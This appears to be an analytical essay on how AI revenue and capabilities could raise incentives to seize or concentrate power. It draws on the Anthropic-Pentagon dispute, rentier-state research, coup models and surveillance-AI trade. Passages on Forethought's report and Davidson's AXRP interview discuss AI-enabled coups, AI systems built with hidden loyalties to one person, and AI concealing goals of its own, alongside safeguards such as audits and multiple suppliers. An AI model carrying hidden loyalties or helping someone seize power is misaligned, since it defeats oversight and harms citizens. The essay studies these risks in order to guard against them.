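The clearest struggle so far between a government and an AI company began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the US Department of Defense. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed the department to stop using Claude and to bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

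Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin found one designation unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military uses the Pentagon considered authorised. The dissenting judge thought that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

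Income seems to have had little to do with the dispute. The government was the customer and asked for no shares or royalties. The whole contract was worth about 0.25% of what Anthropic was earning per year by October. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. Whether the government's motive was punishment or military reliability, the dispute was over what the AI would do.

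Income figures seem to leave out part of what a ruler could gain by seizing control of an AI system. He may want the system because he could use it to watch his opponents or direct his weapons, and that could be worth a great deal to him even if the company that runs it loses money. Most of this value falls under the claim that AI makes power easier to concentrate.

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the same government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to export, and the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. It could get these things through its existing control of export licences and subsidies, without anyone seizing power. AI can therefore make holding office more valuable without any new tax. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)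 reports that Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue.

Segal considers the Chinese Communist Party firmly in command of China's technology companies, even when their interests differ. A weaker state could have too little control, because foreign AI companies might cut off its access during a tax dispute, whereas an oil company has to leave its wells behind.

### Promising to share before the money arrives

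One proposal for making AI companies less valuable to seize is the Windfall Clause, from a 2020 report of that name by O'Keefe and colleagues. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, measured as a share of world output. Signing early costs a company little in expectation, because it probably won't earn that much and doesn't yet know whether it will be the company that does.

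Under the report's illustrative schedule, a company would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $3 trillion in yearly profits would give away $409 billion, or about 14%. A company that earned Nvidia's current net income, about $261 billion a year, would give away only $1.6 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing on their current results.

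The clause would modestly reduce what company insiders could gain from seizing power. It would do less to deter someone who seized the state, because they could tear up the contract or order the courts to ignore it. This is the same commitment problem, since the promise is easiest to enforce while the company is still weak enough for courts to constrain it, but it pays out only if the company becomes extraordinarily powerful. People who relied on the payments might defend them, though billions of people who each received a little would face the free-rider problem. The clause could work better if the company gave shares early to many independent holders, since a usurper would then have to take them back openly.

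Anthropic's founders have voluntarily promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). These gifts go further than the Windfall Clause in some ways, since they don't depend on enormous profits.

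Anthropic's founders can give away their wealth from the company and still keep their voting power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven founders own receives a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to any profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. This arrangement makes control of Anthropic less attractive to someone who wants to be rich, but no less attractive to someone who wants to decide what its AI does.

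## States that live on AI income instead of taxes on workers

Citizens can lose power without anyone seizing it. If a government gets its money from a few AI companies, and machines do the work of its clerks and soldiers, it loses little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue for years with little effect on what the government does.

### Why governments invest in their people

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine assume that governments look after people who pay taxes and who could rebel or vote them out. They reason similarly about companies, saying that a software company does its engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor.

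Drago and Laine next assume that AI able to do most jobs will resemble oil more than the steam engine, in that it will be expensive to build, controlled by a few companies and states, and able to earn money without most people's help. They expect governments to then get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their systems. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, far less than the share that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia.

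One argument is that governments that live on AI income will stop investing in people. On this view, parents will still want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have no economic reason to fund schools.

A rise in AI's share of government revenue doesn't by itself remove the financial incentive to fund schools. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000 in today's money. If the government taxes those earnings at 30%, it gets back $15,000, and it makes the same $5,000 profit whether the rest of its revenue comes from oil, AI or income tax. The year of schooling stops paying for itself only if AI cuts the extra earnings below about $33,000. So a fall in what education adds to pay would be a better warning sign than a rise in AI's share of revenue.

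The size of the AI income can still matter for political reasons. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers living on resources may not want the social changes that public services bring. Suppose a school programme would earn a ruler $1 billion but make him one percentage point more likely to lose office. If office is worth $50 billion to him, the added risk is an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so he builds the schools. If AI raises the value of office to $200 billion, the expected loss rises to $2 billion and he doesn't build them, even though his people are as productive as before.

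Rulers with similar resource incomes have treated their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. For Equatorial Guinea, they report that infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine find little reassurance in this, because a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

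Drago and Laine, in The Intelligence Curse, have more difficulty explaining why votes would not protect people. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and medical care for retired people, few of whom will ever work again, so people who produce little can still do well while their votes count. Drago and Laine answer that political rights depend in the long run on what makes a state competitive. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and both power and wealth then became more widely spread. AI that only a few could afford might concentrate power as bronze did. However, these changes were very slow, so they are weak evidence about whether voters in an established democracy would lose their influence within a few decades.

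### Undoing earlier reforms

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains more fully how people might lose rights they already have. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots, which endangered them, and strikes, which stopped their factories. If robots ran the factories, a strike would stop very little, and elites would have less reason to keep paying for public schools and pensions.

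Suppose these reforms cost factory owners $10 billion a year and prevent a 50% chance each year of unrest that would cost them $30 billion. The reforms save the owners an average of $15 billion a year, which is more than they cost. If automation cuts the damage from unrest to $6 billion, the reforms save only $3 billion a year, and the owners would gain by ending them.

Carvalho compares this with feudalism. A medieval lord ranked far above his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. A family with enough robots might not need anyone. Carvalho imagines such a family owning a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays tax on the profits, and spends the rest on food and on staff who pay tax too. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell nothing that the government could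 tax.

In this scenario the government grows weaker along with its citizens, whereas Drago and Laine expect the government to grow rich on corporate taxes. Carvalho also describes a less extreme case, in which displaced workers stop paying income tax just as they need more help. The government then has to make a deal with the AI companies, which pay more tax in return for a say in how the government spends it. Paying tax would then give representation to a few companies instead of millions of workers. Bates and Lien describe the same bargain between rulers and people who can move their wealth away.

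Carvalho presents this as a worst case that is worth examining even if it is unlikely. One weakness is that owners can't end public pensions by themselves while pensioners and their children can vote. His scenario therefore also requires AI to weaken political opposition, which he suggests it could do through surveillance and through virtual worlds that keep people distracted. He has some evidence for the effect of surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped to quell it. But China has no competitive elections, so this doesn't show how well the systems would work against voters.

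Elites may also disagree among themselves. A politician who is losing to a rival may promise to protect pensions even if his wealthy friends don't want him to. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries.

### A loss of power that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that people could lose influence over the state even if no elite tries to take it from them. The paper distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, for example by voting, from the influence they have because governments can't function without them. Governments need people to pay taxes, to write and interpret laws, and to serve as soldiers, who might refuse an order. AI could replace people in these roles simply because it is cheaper, or because rival countries have already adopted it. Parliament might still vote on every law, but members would ask AI systems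 which laws to pass and how to word them, and the laws might become too complicated to understand without AI.

Kulveit and his co-authors also see a danger in the usual remedy of taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. Governments have depended on their citizens for money, and these payments would reverse that dependence. A worker who joins a protest usually keeps her salary, but someone who lives on a state payment could lose it. Pensioners already live on state payments and often vote against the government, which they can do because courts enforce their legal right to the money. The danger is therefore greatest where officials can stop a particular person's payment at will.

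The three accounts differ about who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect it to go to states and companies that people control, at least for a while. Carvalho expects it to go to a human elite in which AI companies and the security services have partly merged. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows for an outcome in which AI systems run institutions that no human can control.

Their recommendations also differ. Drago and Laine want to build technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments still have a reason to invest in them. Carvalho wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy one person or company controls, as well as whether a merger harms consumers. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

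The size of AI income matters most in Carvalho's account, because the more AI earns, the more owners have to gain from escaping taxes and democratic control. The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen even if competition kept AI profits low, as long as AI replaced people.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

Drago and Laine, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, rely on the comparison with rentier states. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning when he wrote about Iran in 1970, defining a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, added conditions, which AI in the United States currently mostly fails to meet.

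| Condition | Arab oil states in the 1980s | AI in the United States now |
|---|---|---|
| Rents dominate the economy | Oil adds 60 to 80% to GDP | Profits from AI are still a small share of GDP |
| The rents come from abroad | Oil makes up at least 95% of exports | Customers are both American and foreign |
| Few people produce them | 2 to 3% of workers produce and distribute the oil wealth | Few people work for AI companies, but most of the economy still depends on human work |
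| The government receives them directly | Oil provides over 90% of budget revenue | Companies receive the money and the government taxes them |

Beblawi argues that the rents must come from abroad, because rents paid within a country depend on productive people there, just as a landlord can collect rent only from tenants who earn something. AI income still depends on productive people, since the companies that buy AI services sell mostly to people with jobs. But if machines produced everything, rents from within a country could support its rulers without any productive citizens, and Beblawi's reason for requiring foreign rents would no longer apply.

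He also argues that when only a few people control the rents, they can use their wealth to take political power, or else politicians will take the rents from them. Gulf governments mostly avoided this struggle because they received oil money directly. AI money goes to companies first, so either outcome is possible.

The Gulf states are also a useful comparison because foreigners do much of the work there, yet rulers have not left citizens in poverty. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait won over leading families by buying their land at prices that bore little relation to its market value. By the 1980s, according to Beblawi, Gulf governments were providing schooling and health care free or very cheaply, and most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Citizens paid almost no taxes and so asked for much less say in politics. This suggests that people whose labour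 a government hardly needs could live comfortably and still have little power. That future would be milder than the mass poverty that Drago and Laine fear, but very few people would still hold power.

### Does taxation make governments accountable?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tends to make countries less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He tested several explanations. Governments with oil income may tax people so lightly that the public doesn't demand representation. These governments may also spend the money on patronage or the police. Finally, oil-based growth may not bring the social changes, such as more education, that usually help democracy.

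Only the explanation about light taxes depends on citizens no longer funding the government, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ross cites historians who argue that people in early modern England and France demanded representation when their kings tried to raise taxes. He also cites Laurie Brand, who found that Jordan's government faced more pressure for representation after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts rather than demands for democracy.

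In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) also challenges the European history. She argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and began as a legal obligation rather than a right that rulers granted because they were short of money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

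The evidence that oil has helped autocracies last since about 1980 is stronger than the evidence that people stop demanding a say when they stop paying tax. This affects which safeguards might work for AI income. If light taxation were the problem, a government could keep a modest tax on every citizen so that people kept asking how the money was spent. If the problem is patronage and policing, such a tax would achieve little, and it would matter more who could spend the AI revenue and who could check the accounts.

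### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a good legal system and an active press. The state invests its oil revenue abroad through a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Under its budget guideline, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, so politicians can't easily spend a boom on their supporters. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

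Botswana had much less time to prepare. It became independent in 1966, and prospectors found large diamond deposits the following year. Ross puts its mineral exports at 35% of GDP in 1995, compared with 13% for Norway's fuel exports. Botswana did have older institutions to build on, including village assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. The government owns half of the main diamond company. It spent much of the revenue on schools and roads, and saved some in a national fund. The country has held regular elections since independence, but one party won all of them until 2024, when it lost after a slump in diamond sales and handed over power peacefully. Botswana shows that a poor country with large rents can keep holding elections, though the rents may have helped the ruling party stay in office for 58 years.

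Alaska gives some of its oil revenue directly to residents. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. An essay from the Iraqi Economists Network calls this a "share-holding society" and criticises rentier-state theory for neglecting such differences in who owns the oil. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, yet its voters still argue fiercely with politicians about the size of the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The constitution protects the fund's savings but not the yearly payment. Alaska is also weak evidence of what a national ruler could do, because its governor has to obey federal courts and has no independent army.

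These cases suggest that a government can handle a windfall well if courts, elections and public accounts are in place before most of the money arrives. Rich democracies have that chance with AI, since AI companies still earn very little compared with national income.

However, oil did not replace workers in other fields. Norwegians still worked as nurses, teachers and police officers, and most government revenue still came from outside the oil industry. A Norwegian government that ignored the constitution would have faced strikes, falling tax revenue and officials who refused to cooperate. AI might do those jobs and generate most of the revenue. Norway's institutions might survive even then, because people value them and would vote to keep them, but the country's experience with oil can't show whether they would. Until AI replaces most workers, as some forecasts of labour's share expect,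 Norway remains a better guide.

### When rents make democracy cheaper for the rich

The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that rents can help democracy. If oil money pays for schools and pensions, voters have less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy.

Suppose voters want $100 of public services, and the rich would pay $60 of that. Supporting a dictator who refuses to provide the services would cost the rich $40, so they support him. If oil revenue covers half of the $100, the rich pay only $30 under democracy, which is now cheaper for them than supporting the dictator.

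According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. The region's great inequality may be one reason, because wealthy families had a lot to lose from taxes. The findings count against the idea that oil income always favours dictators, although a comparison within one region can't prove that oil caused the difference.

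Dunning's mechanism works best when the rich don't own the oil. A landowner can let voters spend a state oil company's profits because that money doesn't come from him. But much of the income from AI goes to private shareholders, who are often among the richest people in the country. Suppose the rich pay $60 of every $100 spent on public services, and workers pay the other $40. If AI also replaced those workers, the rich would have to pay the whole $100, so democracy would cost them more than before even if voters asked for nothing extra. The rich might not mind if AI had made them so wealthy that $100 hardly mattered, but voters would probably want more from a much richer economy.

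Rich people who own little of the AI industry, such as landlords and many doctors, might side with voters who want to tax it. The mechanism could also work if the public owned much of the industry, as Norwegians own much of their oil wealth. This would give the rich less reason to oppose democracy, but it would also give whoever runs the state control of more money, making control of the state more valuable.

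## Which actors and which countries a larger prize would move

In the coup condition, the prize is multiplied by p, the chance of winning it, so each extra dollar of prize adds p dollars to the average value of an attempt. The table below shows this effect for the colonel from earlier, who would lose $50 million if the coup failed and has a career worth $10 million.

| Chance of success | What another $1 billion of prize is worth to him | Smallest prize that would make him try |
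|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $60 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $6 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $550 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $70 million |

AI could raise both the prize and the chance of success, and these effects multiply. Suppose the prize is $500 million and his chance is 1%. If AI income makes the prize ten times larger, the attempt is worth $0.5 million to him, less than his career is worth. If AI instead makes his chance ten times higher, the attempt is worth $5 million, still too little. If both happen, it is worth $455 million. When his chance is ten times higher, the same growth in the prize adds ten times as much to his incentive, so there is no general way to divide the danger between the size of the prize and the ease of taking it.

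A larger prize also gives plotters a reason to spend more on improving their chances. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $5 million when the prize is $500 million and $50 million when it is $5 billion, so spending $20 million to do it pays off only with the larger prize.

### What AI could do to the chance of success

Military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect each other to refuse to take part. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so in a crisis most of them support whoever they expect to win. A small faction can succeed if the rest of the army believes the faction has already won, but it has almost no chance if every soldier expects the others to stay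 loyal to the constitution.

Forethought thinks AI could weaken this protection in much the same ways that Longview names: systems that replace people who might refuse an order, systems that secretly serve one person, and exclusive access to the best systems. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three would require AI far more capable than existed then, and that the first two would also require governments and armies to use such AI in important roles.

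People who want to stop a seizure of power can use AI too. If AI made the efforts of a plotter and of the judges, journalists and loyal officers opposing him all ten times more effective, his chance of winning a Tullock contest would not change. Forethought also thinks that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. It recommends that AI companies let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. It also recommends that armies buy from more than one supplier and that no single person command enough machines to stage a coup.

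In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that two companies could check each other's systems. Suppose each of two suppliers has a one-in-ten chance of selling the army a system with a hidden loyalty. If the chances are independent, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that both systems have hidden loyalties, and they would also have to be loyal to the same person. But the chances would not be independent if both suppliers used the same AI to design their products.

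Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove such safeguards. It argues, however, that many people would seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity, so taking away those opportunities could prevent most attempts. This is plausible for people who are only mildly tempted, but a larger prize weakens the argument because more people would then think it worth the effort to create an opportunity.

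People who could help a president seize power also have a reason to withhold help, because with advanced AI he could later replace even his closest allies. But this protects a country only while he needs people to begin the takeover.

### When machines do the fighting

In Colombia's coffee regions, higher wages reduced violence because they made fighters more expensive to recruit. If AI replaced these fighters, higher wages would no longer have this effect.

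A small change to Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model shows what could happen instead. In their version the cost of force is the wage, because fighters are people who could be working. If machines do the fighting, the cost is what the machines could earn elsewhere, so the condition becomes

A = rF / (rK + wL)

where F is now the amount of capital that goes into fighting. In their example country, which has 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, suppose that a unit of each earns the same. The amount of fighting is then 50 units, whether people or machines do it. If wages rise by 20% and the return to capital stays the same, fighting falls to 33 units with human fighters but rises to 70 with machines. There is more to take from a better-paid population, and the force needed to take it costs no more than before.

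In this version, a labour-like return makes conflict worse, while a capital-like return reduces it because diverting machines from a factory to a militia means giving up more income. But the model doesn't include a government with its own machines, and few rebel groups could obtain an army of robots. Automated force would mostly help people who already command an army or own a lot of capital.

Wages hardly matter in a palace coup, so automation makes a difference mainly because a machine may carry out an order that a soldier would refuse.

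### Facial recognition in China

The closest evidence on AI and coercive work is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the study of China that Carvalho cites. It combined records of local unrest with about 28,000 contracts that police forces and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. The link between unrest and purchases in the next quarter hardly changed when the researchers accounted for local government revenue, so it doesn't just reflect richer places buying more of everything.

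Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The systems therefore seem to have replaced some officers, but the police still needed people to interpret the results.

It is harder to establish whether the technology reduced unrest, because governments bought more of it where unrest was already common. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on local politics. They found that weather that usually leads to unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI. The effect fell by about half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

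The estimate of a quarter is imprecise and, in the main comparison, significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also caution that China's political stability does not come mainly from AI.

This study is about a government's ability to defend its power rather than its desire to do so. Local officials were reacting to protests, not to a rise in the value of their positions. In Caselli and Tesei's terms, the study suggests that AI makes self-preservation spending more effective, which would lower the income at which a ruler turns autocratic.

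However, one of its findings does concern income. Two years after a company won its first contract from a security agency in a place with high unrest, it was producing about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers. Such a contract also tripled the likelihood that the company would start exporting. Autocrats have often had reason to fear new technology, because it can enrich people they don't control. In this case, spending on repression helped an industry grow, so the government could gain both control and income.

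### Who would respond to a larger prize

Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Wealthy owners and foreign governments could also gain from helping someone else take power.

| Actor | What they would gain | What they already have | What they could lose | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | More years in control of AI revenue and of how the state uses AI | Legal authority over the army, police and budget | Office, and sometimes freedom | Cooperation from officials, courts and soldiers |
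| Military officer | The treasury, or a secure budget for the army | A salary, a pension and some troops | Career, freedom or life | Support, or at least inaction, from other officers |
| AI company leader | Political control, and safety from regulation or seizure | A fortune and early access to the best systems | The company, the fortune and freedom | Staff, chips, customers and auditors who notice nothing |
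| Wealthy owner | Lower taxes and secure property | Money and access to politicians | Property, if the other side wins | Politicians or soldiers who will act |
| Foreign government | A friendly ruler, and access to chips, models or markets | Its own state and revenue | Trade, reputation or peace | Allies inside the country |

A larger prize would probably influence heads of state the most. A colonel has to risk everything on one coup attempt, but a president can take many small steps while staying in office. If AI quadruples the value of office to him, it also quadruples what he gains from each step that makes him slightly more likely to keep it, such as appointing a friend to the electoral commission. If parliament blocks the appointment, he loses very little. He can also act openly, as Davidson points out in the AXRP interview, because he can claim a legitimate reason for each step.

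Officers on fixed salaries have the outside options least likely to keep up with AI income. But officers are dangerous because soldiers follow them, and automation would replace those soldiers. Officers are therefore most likely to respond to a larger prize while AI income is growing and armies still depend on people. Some might act sooner because they expect to lose their troops.

AI company leaders already receive a good deal of AI income legally, so they have less to gain from taking over a state and much more to lose. Suppose an executive has a fortune worth $10 billion, and going to prison would be as bad for her as losing another $10 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of success, she would attempt a takeover only if the prize exceeded $190 billion, compared with $550 million for the colonel. Davidson told AXRP that a company leader would also face a bigger technical obstacle than a president,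 because he would have to hide the plan from employees and outside testers. Someone might still find the evidence years later.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested a further deterrent. He argued that a company that can build an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI is also hiding goals of its own. But Davidson thought a company that already considered its AI safe enough to sell would probably trust it with a hidden loyalty too, though he agreed that serious worry about misalignment would make a company more hesitant.

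Fear of losing what they have may motivate company leaders more than hope of gaining control of the treasury. The more an AI company earns, the more a government could gain by taxing it heavily or taking it over, and the more the company's leaders stand to gain from influence over that government.

The same is true of owners, most of whom would never consider a coup. Suppose that voters want to raise the tax on a group of owners' profits from 20% to 50%, and that $1 billion of legal political spending would make the increase five percentage points less likely. If the owners' profits are $10 billion a year, the spending saves them $150 million a year on average and takes almost seven years to pay for itself. If their profits are $100 billion a year, it saves them $1.5 billion a year on average and pays for itself within the first year.

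A foreign government can improve a local plotter's chances by supplying money, weapons or AI systems. In 1954 the United States organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform had taken unused land from the American-owned United Fruit Company. Historians disagree about whether the company's losses or the fear of communism mattered more. If AI made a country's chips or data centres very valuable, other governments might have similarly mixed motives for backing a plot there.

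### Ideology and fear

People who want power for reasons other than money respond less to income. Suppose a plotter values reshaping society at $5 billion, and controlling the state would also bring him $500 million in income. Doubling that income would raise his total prize by only 9%. Doubling his chance of success would make the expected gain from an attempt about twice as large, before subtracting what he expects to lose if he fails. Growing returns to AI would therefore have little effect on a committed ideologue, but AI that made seizing power easier would affect him as much as anyone.

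Fear of a rival makes staying out worse, so it can prompt an attempt to take power even when the prize has not changed. The colonel with a one-in-ten chance at $500 million does not try, because the attempt is worth $5 million and his career is worth $10 million. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will take power and do $50 million worth of harm to him. Staying out is then worth 0.75 × $10 million − 0.25 × $50 million = −$5 million, which is less than the attempt is worth, so he tries.

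A larger prize can still add to that fear. If everyone knows that control has become more valuable, each person has more reason to suspect the others of planning to take it.

### Democracies and autocracies

The prize could be largest in the United States, where the leading American AI companies operate. But it is an established democracy, and its institutions make seizing power hardest. Like Bermeo, Davidson says in the AXRP interview that the greater danger in such a country is a leader who removes the checks on himself. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

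A very large prize could make up for a small chance of winning it, depending on what the actor wants. A one-in-a-hundred chance of controlling $1 trillion is worth $10 billion on average, while a one-in-five chance of controlling $10 billion is worth only $2 billion. But hardly anyone values the last $990 billion of that trillion as much as the first $10 billion. For someone who cares only about becoming very rich, the one-in-five chance is much better, so a smaller country with weaker institutions, where the prize is smaller but easier to seize, is the more tempting target. The trillion matters more to someone who wants to do things that only a huge budget allows, such as dominating other countries.

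When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He roughly assumed a 40% chance that someone powerful would be willing to do something egregious and about a 40% chance that the plan would work, which together give 16%. He wondered whether the answer should be higher because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. His estimate is little evidence for or against the claim that a larger prize increases incentives to concentrate power, because he did not base it on how much AI would earn.

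A larger prize would probably have the most effect in weak democracies and mild autocracies. Their rulers still have power to gain, and the courts and officials who might stop them are often easy to replace. This fits a study that found export windfalls affected mild autocracies more than entrenched ones, although it found no harm in democracies as a group.

In an entrenched autocracy, the ruler already has the prize. More AI income would give him another reason to make his position permanent, and AI might let him do so. Davidson considers this very likely in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders start from such a strong position. Citizens would lose the hope of changing the government later, but a scale such as Polity2 might not register this loss, because power in these countries is already concentrated.

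Some safeguards would also work differently in an autocracy. An AI system that always obeyed the law would protect an elected government from a coup, but it would also protect a dictator from his people. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that a strict rule might prevent too much change. He added that any country that automates its army will decide in advance, perhaps without meaning to, whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis.

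### Countries that make AI and countries that buy it

Most of the profit from AI goes to companies in a few countries. A country that imports AI may therefore gain better tools of control without its government becoming a much larger prize.

Surveillance systems already spread in this way. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) follows up the Chinese study with data on 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such difference.

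The average mature democracy made about twice as many surveillance AI deals as the average autocracy or weak democracy, mainly because mature democracies tend to be richer. Among countries with similar GDP, the two groups were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI, but autocracies and weak democracies were less likely to buy other advanced technology. The two groups therefore differed in what they chose to buy and from whom.

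They were also more likely to buy AI from China in years of political unrest, and in those years their elections and media tended to become less free. Beraja and colleagues did not find this in mature democracies. They interpret the purchases as one part of a wider effort to consolidate control, so the AI may have accompanied the decline without causing much of it. The data come largely from company announcements, which may omit the most sensitive deals. They also end in 2021, before governments could buy the much more capable systems that exist now.

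The earlier Brookings version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* reports that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China if they had little domestic AI investment. The growth of AI has so far offered these governments more help with control than extra income.

Dependence on a foreign supplier can also restrain a ruler, because the supplier may refuse to sell or may build in limits on the system's use. Davidson told AXRP that he expected this only to delay the problem, since China would develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that wanted it. China's record as an exporter makes that expectation reasonable.

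In a country that produces AI, current profits may understate the prize. American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. Davidson suggests that a dictator could make them all charge foreigners as much as possible. If competing companies earned $100 billion a year abroad and a dictator could raise this to $500 billion, today's profits would be only a fifth of the prize. He could raise prices this way only if foreign customers had no good alternative, such as a Chinese system or a free open-weight model.

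*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many groups within and between them. This could weaken the incentive to seize power, because someone who seized one government would control a smaller part of the industry, and other countries could cut them off from the rest. But spreading the industry would also give more countries something worth seizing, so the choice of countries matters. Moving a data centre from a stable democracy to a fragile one might leave the total prize unchanged but make part of it easier to seize.
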